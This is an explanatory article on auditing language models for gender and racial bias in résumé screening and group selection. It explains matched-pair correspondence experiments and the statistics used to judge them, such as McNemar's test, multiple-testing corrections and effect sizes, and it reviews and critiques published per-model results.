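# Gender and related bias in language models' hiring and group-selection decisions

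## What does it mean to test a language model for bias in selection?

Some employers use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read job applications and decide which applicants go forward. Researchers test these models for gender bias by giving a model the same application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and comparing the answers. In one example, a résumé for an entry-level office job lists an associate degree, two years as a receptionist and a few skills. The model answers "no" when the name is Sarah Becker and "yes" when it is Scott Becker, with every other word the same.

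The example is invented, but real tests have the same form. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning they differ only in the attribute being tested. If the answers differ, the name is the obvious explanation, but a model can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so one pair proves very little. Researchers therefore run thousands of pairs and use a significance test to check whether the differences favour one group more often than chance would explain. They run the same kind of test for race, age and other attributes, and for other selection tasks, such as picking a shortlist, a team or a committee.

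### How a language model screens an applicant

A language model continues a text piece by piece, by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. To use it as a screener, someone writes a text (the prompt) that contains a job description, an application and an instruction about what to decide, and takes the model's continuation as the decision.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a very bare version of the test. They told the model to act as a hiring manager screening one application, then gave it the job posting, reduced to the firm, job title, location and date, and the candidate's profile in a structured format. The model had to reply with one word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no". The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero so that it would always give its most probable answer. They then calculated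 each group's callback rate, the share of its applications that got a "yes", and subtracted one rate from the other to get the gap.

In other studies, models assess applicants without choosing among them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had models rate applicants for teaching jobs in a large American school district. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for a salary estimate, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short written rationale. Someone has to set a cut-off before a rating or salary estimate can determine who is selected, so a difference in ratings may or may not change who gets an interview.

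People worried about automated hiring before these models existed. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. Employers who use a general-purpose language model today usually don't supply past résumés to train it, and any bias the model has was there before they wrote a prompt.

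### The correspondence experiment and its human baselines

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications, assign the names at random and count the replies. Ordinary employment statistics can show that Black workers earn less than white workers with similar schooling, but employers may have seen something in the applications that the statistics leave out. Assigning names at random rules out that explanation, because the names are then unrelated to the rest of the application. Earlier researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but the actors in a pair always differed somewhat and knew what the study was about.

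*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the classic experiment, which tested for racial bias by sending nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and one résumé in each pair had a distinctively Black name. Applicants with white names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé helped white applicants more than Black ones, which widened the gap, so a gap measured on one kind of résumé may not hold for another.

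The larger baseline is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed to send eight applications to each job, in four pairs of one Black name and one white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

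Papers on language models use this result as a benchmark but disagree on its size. Keita and colleagues give the gap as 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers after adjusting for employer and occupation. The original study supports the 2.1-point figure, which is the average difference in contact rates, favouring white names, after small adjustments for the other details the researchers randomized and for region and timing. That figure already compares applications within employers, because both applications in a pair went to the same job.

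No 1.6-point average of the kind Gao and colleagues describe appears in the original. The number does turn up there, with other meanings:

- In a model that lets the effect of every attribute differ by race, 1.6 points is the gap for one reference applicant: a man under 40 with no degree and no listed club or pronouns.
- An alternative estimate in the appendix, which allows for firms that favour Black applicants, implies an average firm gap of about 1.6 points.
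- One method of estimating how much the gap varies from firm to firm gives a standard deviation that the text reports as 1.6 points. This is a measure of spread and not a gap at all.

The choice of figure affects how a model compares with people. A model that favoured white names by 2 points would look about as biased as large American employers on one figure and more biased on the other.

Percentage points can also mislead, because the same gap is relatively larger when employers call back fewer applicants. Gao and colleagues put the 2004 gap at about 3.2 points, fairly close to the later experiment's 2.1. But employers in 2004 called back so few applicants that 3.2 points meant about 50% more callbacks for white names. In the later experiment, employers contacted nearly a quarter of all applicants, so 2.1 points came to 9% of the Black contact rate.

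Kline and colleagues found an average gender gap of almost exactly zero, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out a gap of about 0.6 points or more in either direction. (They assigned gender at random to each application but did not balance it within pairs, so this estimate is less precise than the one for race.) Gender did make a difference, but in opposite directions at different firms. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 points, larger than the figure for race. The estimates for clothing stores favoured women by 6.1 points on average, and those for two wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4. The effect of a woman's name was also 1.4 points more favourable for white applicants than for Black ones. An average over many jobs can hide such differences in a language model's decisions as easily as in a labour market.

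### What changes when the employer is a machine

Gaebler and colleagues proposed using correspondence experiments to audit language models, noting that neither regulations nor the research literature gave clear guidance on how to do so. The method works well on language models, and in one respect better than on employers. A human recruiter would notice two identical résumés under different names, so the experiments on employers varied the work histories and layouts and relied on randomization to even out the differences over thousands of applications. A language model ordinarily retains nothing from one separate request to the next, so a researcher can submit exactly the same application under two names and compare the results directly. These comparisons are also easy to repeat, and Gao and colleagues gave every model they tested 24,024 Black–white pairs.

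Deciding what to vary is harder. A first name is the usual gender cue, but names also carry hints of age, class and national origin. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and could not detect any difference between names within a combination. These results suggest that the choice of name within a group matters little to human recruiters, but a model may have picked up particular associations with particular names, which is a good reason to use many names.

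Real applications reveal gender through more than a name, so Keita and colleagues varied several cues at once. One of their candidates appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, with the pronouns "she/her" and a description as an "understanding" professional, and again as Mr. Ryan Allen, "he/him" and "technical". The work history, education and skills are identical. A model that prefers Mr. Allen may be responding to the word "technical", which an employer could defend as relevant to the job. The researchers therefore ran a separate comparison in which both versions carried the same descriptive wording. Without a check of that kind, a difference between two such profiles cannot be attributed to any one cue, such as the name.

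### One applicant, two applicants or a pool

Studies put the selection task to a model in three formats, and the same leaning can look tiny in one and enormous in another.

When a model judges one applicant at a time, it can advance both the male-named and female-named versions of a résumé, or neither. The name changes the outcome only for applications near the borderline. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model scores applications out of 100, advances those that reach 70, and adds one point for a man's name. A résumé that scores 69.5 under the name Sarah Becker scores 70.5 under Scott Becker and gets a phone screen. A résumé that scores 85 or 40 gets the same decision under either name. If few applications fall between 69 and 70, the gap in callback rates will be very small.

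Researchers can also put two equally qualified applicants, a woman and a man, in the same prompt and ask the model to choose one. A model that consistently rates the man one point higher would choose him every time. Real models are noisier, but a forced choice between equals still magnifies a slight preference. Without gender bias, the model should choose each applicant half the time. Researchers have to run every comparison in both orders, because models can also show position bias, a tendency to choose a candidate for its place in the prompt. They must also decide whether to allow ties, because a model that has to choose will show a preference where it might otherwise have expressed none.

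In the remaining format, the model picks several people from a pool, say five out of twenty. If the candidates are equally qualified, the natural benchmark is the make-up of the pool. If ten of the twenty are women, women should fill half the places on average over many trials. Unlike in the other formats, the choices can depend on one another. A model might consistently produce mixed groups, for example by picking a woman for the last place because the first four were men. Tests on single applicants cannot reveal this pattern, and "bias for women" or "bias for men" may not be the right name for it.

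A 2-point gap in callback rates and a 60–40 split in forced choices are therefore on different scales. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how close the applicants were to the borderline and how noisy the model's answers are.

### A measured shift and an unfair one

In this field, "bias" has a descriptive sense and a normative one, and people often switch between them mid-argument. In the descriptive sense, bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute, which is what a matched-pair test measures. The normative sense also requires the shift to be unfair, which matched-pair tests alone can't establish, however many pairs are used.

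Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that systematically favours one group fails the requirement of equal treatment, whichever group it favours. The main argument against this is that if women in some field faced more obstacles on the way to the same résumé, equal records may not reflect equal ability, and a modest tilt towards women could count as a correction. That argument needs evidence about the obstacles and about the size of a suitable correction, and a matched-pair test provides neither. Most of its supporters would also reject similar reasoning in other cases. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer treats individuals according to beliefs about their group's average productivity, rather than out of simple dislike for the group. A correspondence experiment cannot distinguish between the two, and Kline and colleagues note that American law typically prohibits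 both.

A gap of zero does not establish that a screener is fair, either. Because the test holds the résumé constant, it cannot detect a rule that is applied to every résumé alike but disadvantages one group. A model that rejected everyone with a two-year career break would give Sarah and Scott Becker the same answer every time, but it would turn away more women than men wherever women take more such breaks. Kline and colleagues mention a real dispute like this, in which the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that allegedly disadvantaged women. They also note that an experiment of this kind can miss bias that appears only at a later stage of hiring, or among applicants stronger or weaker than the ones the researchers invented. This applies to tests of models as much as to tests of people.

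## How can a systematic bias be told from chance?

Suppose a model judges 100 matched pairs of résumés, each with one version for Sarah Becker and one for Scott Becker. In 90 pairs it gives both versions the same answer. In the other ten, called discordant pairs, it advances only one version: Scott's eight times and Sarah's twice. This 8–2 split could reflect a bias toward men or just chance. If the name made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor Scott or Sarah, like a coin toss. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as lopsided as 8–2, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

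The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no systematic difference. The 11% is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the Becker result doesn't qualify. A p-value is not the probability that the model is unbiased, because the calculation assumes that it is.

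### McNemar's test on a real model

Gao and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on their 24,024 Black–white pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points favouring white names.

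With a fair coin, the 1,396 discordant pairs would split about 698 to 698, and a typical chance deviation (one standard deviation) would be about 19 pairs. The actual count of 953 is 255 above the even split, more than 13 standard deviations. McNemar's test condenses the comparison into one number. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

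The subtracted 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Any statistic above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. A statistic of 185.6 has a p-value of roughly 3 in 10⁴², so chance is not a plausible explanation. The approximation is poor for small counts like the Beckers' ten pairs, so it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly in those cases. The software library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to this exact method below 25 discordant pairs.

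A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap, which a p-value does not. The standard error of GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, meaning its typical chance error, is about 0.155 points, calculated from the discordant pairs. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 2.12 points gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

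Even at temperature zero, when a model should give the same answer every time, the result of a hiring test depends on which postings, names and work histories the researchers happened to use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for this kind of chance by treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. If a model's sampled answer is "yes" 70% of the time for Scott and 60% for Sarah, it will be "yes" for both at temperature zero, which hides the difference.

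Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because the two versions in a pair share the same job and work history, and differences in these cause most of the noise. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini advanced 48% of applicants, with a gap of 0.61 percentage points favouring Black names. If the two groups had been separate samples of unrelated applicants, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points and the gap would not have been significant. With pairing, the standard error is about 0.13 points and the p-value is about 0.0000015.

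A statistically significant difference can still come from a mistake in the study's design. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an example in their own audit of five models. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, a highly significant difference (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.42). But their schedule had accidentally put more of the Black names on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications. Because the error was in the schedule, a larger sample would only have made them more confident in the wrong result.

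### Four pairs from one posting

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and something in a posting, such as the firm or the city, might sway the model's choice the same way in all four. In the extreme case, where the four pairs always gave the same result, the experiment would contain only 6,006 independent observations, and the true standard error would be twice the calculated one.

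To account for possible similarity between pairs from the same posting, Gao and colleagues used a bootstrap that resampled whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from the original 6,006, each with its four pairs, and put each one back after drawing it, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated the gap in this new sample, repeated the process 2,000 times, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the gaps. If pairs from the same posting tend to favor the same side, the gaps vary more from one resample to the next and the interval widens.

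For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gave an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, which matches the simple calculation to two decimals. Pairing had probably removed most of what the four pairs had in common, since an easier posting raises both versions' chances. Clustering mattered more in a gender result for Gemma-4-31B, which advanced only the woman in 586 pairs and only the man in 499. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.009, while the version that allows for clustering gives 0.023.

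Treating related items as independent causes larger errors in some other tests. Miller measured a standard error three times the naive one on a reading test that asked 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Its own method resamples each question together with its rewordings because, like pairs from one posting, rewordings of one question are not independent.

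Researchers also have to choose the right cluster. Gaebler and colleagues generated many artificial applications from each real one, so they clustered their errors by the real application. Names can form clusters too. If a model rated one name lower, every pair with that name would be affected, and resampling postings would not reveal this because every resample would contain the same names. Gaebler and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that let the effect vary by name, and their estimates barely changed. Vohra and Ravikiran dropped each of their 40 name pairs in turn, which had similarly little effect.

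### Testing fourteen models at once

At a significance threshold of 0.05, one in twenty tests of an unbiased model will, on average, give a false alarm. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias. If none had been biased and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With fourteen models, each p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results declared significant. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own limit, which is 0.05 × 1/14 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/14 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. They find the largest p-value within its limit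 and declare it and all the smaller ones significant.

In Gao and colleagues' race results, the eight smallest p-values are so small that they pass either way. The corrections disagree about the ninth.

| Rank | Model | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GPT-4o-mini | below 0.00001 | 0.0036 | 0.0286 |
| 9 | Grok-4.1-fast | 0.019 | 0.0036 | 0.0321 |
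| 10 | Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.041 | 0.0036 | 0.0357 |
| 11 | Claude 3 Haiku | about 0.08 | 0.0036 | 0.0393 |

Without a correction, ten models show a significant gap. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves nine and Bonferroni eight. Gao and colleagues used Bonferroni, which suits a study that accuses particular models by name. Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense for a first screening, when someone will check the flagged models again. (For the thirteen models they tested on gender, Gao and colleagues print a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, but 0.05 ÷ 13 is 0.0038. The slip changes none of their conclusions.)

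The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they didn't report, as Chandrahas points out. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that applies nine measures to ten versions of the applications, for a total of 90 evaluations. At a threshold of 0.05, an unbiased system would produce four or five false alarms on average. The researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all 90. One borderline finding was for the neutral baseline, to which they had added no sign of identity, so a borderline flag in such an audit need not mean bias.

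### A gap can be certain and small

Statistical significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap. If GPT-3.5-turbo's experiment had only 240 pairs, with the discordant ones splitting 10 to 4, the gap would be slightly larger, at 2.5 points, but the p-value would rise to 0.18. A big enough sample makes almost any difference significant. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models rate CVs from 1 to 10 and found a difference between men and women with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁷. The average ratings, reported in the study's preprint (Rozado, 2025), were 8.61 for men and 8.65 for women.

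Researchers therefore also report an effect size, which measures how large a difference is and does not grow with the sample. For ratings, a common choice is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Rozado's was 0.09, which the study calls negligible. For percentages, the counterpart is Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a point or two matters relatively more. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced roughly 92% of applicants with white names and 90% of those with Black names, which gives an *h* of about 0.07. The same gap between rates near 50% would give 0.04. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the GPT-3.5-turbo difference is below the threshold for a small effect, although its p-value is 3 in 10⁴².

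That convention is little help in judging whether a gap matters. If the experiment's gap carried over to real applications, an employer that used GPT-3.5-turbo to screen 100,000 people, half of them with Black names, would turn away about 1,060 applicants with Black names whom it would have advanced if they had had white names.

The choice of comparison can also change *h*. In Rozado's main experiment, models chose between a woman and a man and picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Rozado compares 56.9% with the men's 43.1%, gets an *h* of 0.28 and calls the effect small to medium. Comparing 56.9% with the 50% that an unbiased model would produce gives an *h* of 0.14. The first comparison counts the same shift twice, because every point that women gain is a point that men lose.

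### Choosing the woman means rejecting the man

The same double counting affects the significance test. Rozado used a two-proportion z-test, which compares percentages from two independent samples, such as the recovery rates for two different drugs. Rozado reports a z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, of 33.99. But the experiment had only one sample. Rozado counted each of its 30,690 valid choices twice, once as a success or failure for women and again as the opposite for men, as if there had been 61,380 separate observations. Because z grows with the square root of the sample size, doubling the sample inflates z by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two.

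The right comparison is between the women's share and one half:

*z* = (0.569 − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ 30,690) ≈ 24

Pollsters face the same problem when they report a candidate's lead. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, explain that two candidates' shares in one poll depend on each other, and that the variance of the lead is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², divided by the sample size. When the two shares add up to 1, this is exactly twice what the formula for independent samples gives. Journalists often make a bigger mistake by comparing the lead with the margin of error for a single share. Hill argues in *Should More Polls Be Interpreted as Too Close to Call?* that this makes the interval too narrow by a factor of two in two-candidate races.

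When a model judges applicants one at a time, two versions of the same résumé tend to succeed or fail together, so a test that treats their outcomes as independent understates the evidence of bias. When the model must choose between two applicants, one's success is the other's failure, so the same test overstates the evidence.

The error doesn't change the conclusion from Rozado's pooled result, because chance would essentially never produce even the correct z of 24. It affects only the z-scores and p-values, since the interval Rozado gives for the odds of choosing the woman, 1.29 to 1.35, has the right width for 30,690 independent choices. But it matters for single models, each of which made about 1,395 choices. If a model chose the woman 52.3% of the time, the two-proportion test gives a z of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.015, while the correct test gives 1.7 and 0.086, so the result is significant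 at the 5% level only under the faulty test. Before any correction for multiple tests, the faulty test needs a share of 51.9% for significance and the correct test needs 52.6%. The faulty test would find bias in an unbiased model about one time in six, instead of one in twenty.

Rozado reports that all 22 models significantly favoured women after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When every result passes, the largest p-value only has to meet the same 0.05 limit as it would without the correction, so the least biased model gets no extra protection against a chance result. The claim about all 22 would fail if any model chose women between 51.9% and 52.6% of the time. This doesn't affect the results for models well above that range.

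Even the z of 24 is approximate. Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped. A model that prefers one CV for its content will choose it both times, and so will pick the woman once and the man once. The women's share therefore varies less than a series of coin tosses would, and the true z could be higher. But all 22 models worked from the same 700 job descriptions, which could lower the pooled z. For a single model, a better test would be McNemar's, which treats the two presentations as a pair and compares how often the model chose the woman both times with how often it chose the man both times.

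### Shuffling the labels

All these tests rely on a formula for what chance would produce, while a permutation test estimates it by shuffling the gender labels. Researchers swap "man" and "woman" in a random selection of pairs, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. If gender made no difference, the labels would be interchangeable, so the shuffled gaps show how large a gap chance alone can produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The method works for scores and ranks as well as yes-or-no decisions, and the data don't need to follow a bell curve.

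*JobFair* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) used permutation tests on ten models. The researchers took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with no gender line. A model scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked each résumé's three versions from 1 (best) to 3, giving tied versions the average of their places. In healthcare, GPT-3.5's scores gave the female versions an average rank of 1.89 and the male versions 2.21. A gap that large hardly ever appeared in 100,000 random shuffles (p = 0.00001).

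Wang and colleagues ran 100 tests, so they set their Bonferroni threshold at 0.0005. GPT-4's gap in construction, which also favoured women, had a p-value of 0.001. This was not significant in their study, though it would have been if they had run only that test.

Researchers have looked for two kinds of bias. Level bias is a difference in average outcomes, which is what most studies mean by bias. Spread bias is a difference in how widely outcomes vary. If men and women both average 7 out of 10, but men's scores range from 5 to 9 and women's from 6 to 8, comparing the averages would show no difference. Yet an employer that interviews only people who score above 8 would interview only men, and one that rejects only people who score below 6 would reject only men.

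Seven of the ten models had a significant level bias against men in at least one industry. No model had a significant spread bias in either ranks or scores, but the tests would probably have missed all but large differences. Variances are harder to estimate than averages, and the tests used 100 résumés per industry and a significance threshold of 0.0005.

Wang and colleagues also calculated impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. They counted the male version of a résumé as selected if it ranked at least as high as the female version. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule flagged fewer models than the permutation tests did, and the researchers conclude that it is not sensitive enough. But the ratio measures the size of a gap, while a permutation test checks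 whether chance could explain it. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap in Gao and colleagues' experiment, for example, is small enough to pass the rule, with an impact ratio of about 0.98, but is statistically significant under McNemar's test.

### When a test finds nothing

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly have produced the data, not that the gap is zero. The Beckers' 8–2 split wasn't significant, but ten discordant pairs are too few to distinguish chance from a strong bias for men, which could easily have produced the same split.

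The confidence interval shows which gaps a null result rules out. For GPT-5.4-mini, Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap, with an interval running from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 in favour of white names. This rules out anything close to the 2.1-point gap favouring white names that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers. An interval from 5 points one way to 5 points the other would also have been "not significant", but it would have ruled out almost nothing of interest.

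Sorting models into biased and unbiased by whether their p-values fall below 0.05 is also a mistake. In the same experiment, before any correction, Grok-4.1-fast had a significant gap of 0.40 points favouring Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had a non-significant gap of 0.35 points in the same direction. These results are not evidence that the two models differ.

Wang and colleagues make a more consequential mistake of this kind. They tested whether the bias was statistical discrimination, in which a model uses gender to fill in for missing information. If it was, the gap between men and women should change when a résumé gets shorter, so they cut the résumés to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their content. For eight of the ten models, the change in the gap was not significant at 0.0005. They conclude that these models' bias is "taste-based", meaning a fixed preference that more information would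 not alter. But GPT-4o's p-value was 0.0012, and three more of the eight had p-values below 0.03. Applied to these ten tests alone, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction would find a significant change in six models. A strict threshold reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, so failing to meet it is poor evidence that an effect is absent.

To support a claim of no bias, researchers need to show that their test would have detected bias if it existed. Before their main experiments, Gaebler and colleagues measured how much a model's ratings of the same applicant varied from run to run, and calculated that they could detect differences of 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Researchers can also plant a known bias and check that the test recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of medical patients. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as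 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The most direct approach is an equivalence test, in which researchers name in advance the smallest effect they would care about and then test whether the data exclude effects of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which models had rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher than white ones and placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower in rankings. In hiring, none of their comparisons was significant after correction. They could also exclude a rating advantage for Black applicants above 0.084 points and a ranking penalty for Asian applicants above 0.052 positions, both below the margins, though they had to add 12,000 ranked applications to get the ranking result. In lending and medical triage, the smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were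 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

Even a successful equivalence test covers only the kind of applications it included. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for yes-or-no hiring decisions was very precise, with a gap of 0.2 points favouring white names and an interval from 0.5 points favouring white names to 0.2 points favouring Black names. But all of those decisions concerned the same twelve résumés under different names, and another twelve with more borderline cases could produce a larger gap.

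## What happens when a model judges one applicant at a time?

When a model judges one application at a time, swapping a man's name for a woman's leaves most of its decisions unchanged. When a decision changes, most models released since 2024 tend to favor women. The broadest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who asked models from eight companies the same yes-or-no question about a phone screen.

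### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues drew their 6,006 postings from a commercial database of job advertisements. They identified entry-level jobs by words in the title, such as "analyst" or "assistant", and matched the mix of firms to the large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For the gender test, each candidate profile appeared under four names, one for each combination of Black or white and man or woman. They compared the man with the woman of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model.

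| Model | Released | Gender gap in points | Racial gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1.92 for men | 2.12 for white names |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 5.80 for women | 0.35 for Black names (n.s.) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 1.85 for women | 0.61 for Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 0.84 for women | 3.01 for Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 0.53 for women | 0.16 for Black names (n.s.) |
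| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 0.03 for women (n.s.) | 0.37 for Black names* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.68 for women | 0.16 for Black names (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 2.12 for women | 1.04 for Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.41 for women | 0.70 for Black names |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | not tested | 0.40 for Black names* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 0.63 for women | 1.04 for Black names |
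| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.11 for men (n.s.) | 0.14 for Black names (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 0.18 for women* | 0.67 for Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 0.67 for women | 1.60 for Black names |

In the table, "n.s." means not significant, and an asterisk marks a gap that is significant only before a Bonferroni correction. (Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

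GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. It advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Of the twelve later models, ten significantly favoured women (nine after the correction) and two showed no detectable gap. On race, seven of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names after the correction, and none significantly favoured white names. Most of the gaps are small, and nine of the twelve later models had a gender gap of less than one point.

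The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only about a quarter of applicants. With a 5.80-point gap, it advanced roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The resulting impact ratio of about 0.79 is just under the four-fifths threshold, and it is the only result in the audit that falls below it. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so its gap looks small as a ratio of callback rates, but it rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

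GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues don't comment on the difference, which is hard to explain because they say they kept the instruction constant and both tests drew on the same postings. The model's race and gender gaps were both small, but whatever more than tripled its callback rate could also have affected them.

Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of bias changed between generations of models, most clearly in OpenAI's. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and white applicants, GPT-4o-mini favoured women and Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender or racial gap. They suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model they leave out of this account, fits it fairly well, since its gender gap falls between those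 of the models before and after it. Other companies' models fit less well. The gender gap in Anthropic's models shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41, but the racial gap did not shrink. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta's two Llama models differ greatly in size and were released only months apart, so comparing them reveals little about change between generations.

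The paper also reports that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, but it gives no correlation coefficient. The correlation calculated from its table is about 0.31 across the thirteen models, which is not significant with so few models, and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no significant racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap. Most later models favour both women and Black applicants, but the size of one gap doesn't predict the size of the other, so the results only weakly support the idea that a single mechanism produces both.

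The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Every model received the same instruction, all the jobs were entry-level, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can do before answering. Several of the models are small, cheap versions, such as Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's "mini" models. An employer with thousands of applications might well choose one of these, but the results may not hold for the larger versions.

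### When the effect of gender depends on race

An average gap between women and men can hide different gaps among Black and white applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this in GPT-3.5. They downloaded 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and randomly recombined the work histories, education and skills into about 361,000 fictitious applicants. Each applicant got only one name, so the study relies on randomization rather than matched pairs. The model scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

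Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than white ones. The picture changes when the four groups are compared separately with white men:

| | Women | Men | Women's advantage within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0.38 above white men | 0.30 below white men | 0.68 |
| White applicants | 0.22 above white men | (baseline) | 0.22 |

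A woman's name raised a Black applicant's score three times as much as a white applicant's. A Black name raised a woman's score by about 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall racial difference of 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. An auditor who checked only race could have passed this model, even though it scored Black men lower than any other group.

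Researchers call this an intersectional effect, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on another. Kline and colleagues found the opposite pattern among human employers, where a woman's name helped white applicants more than Black applicants.

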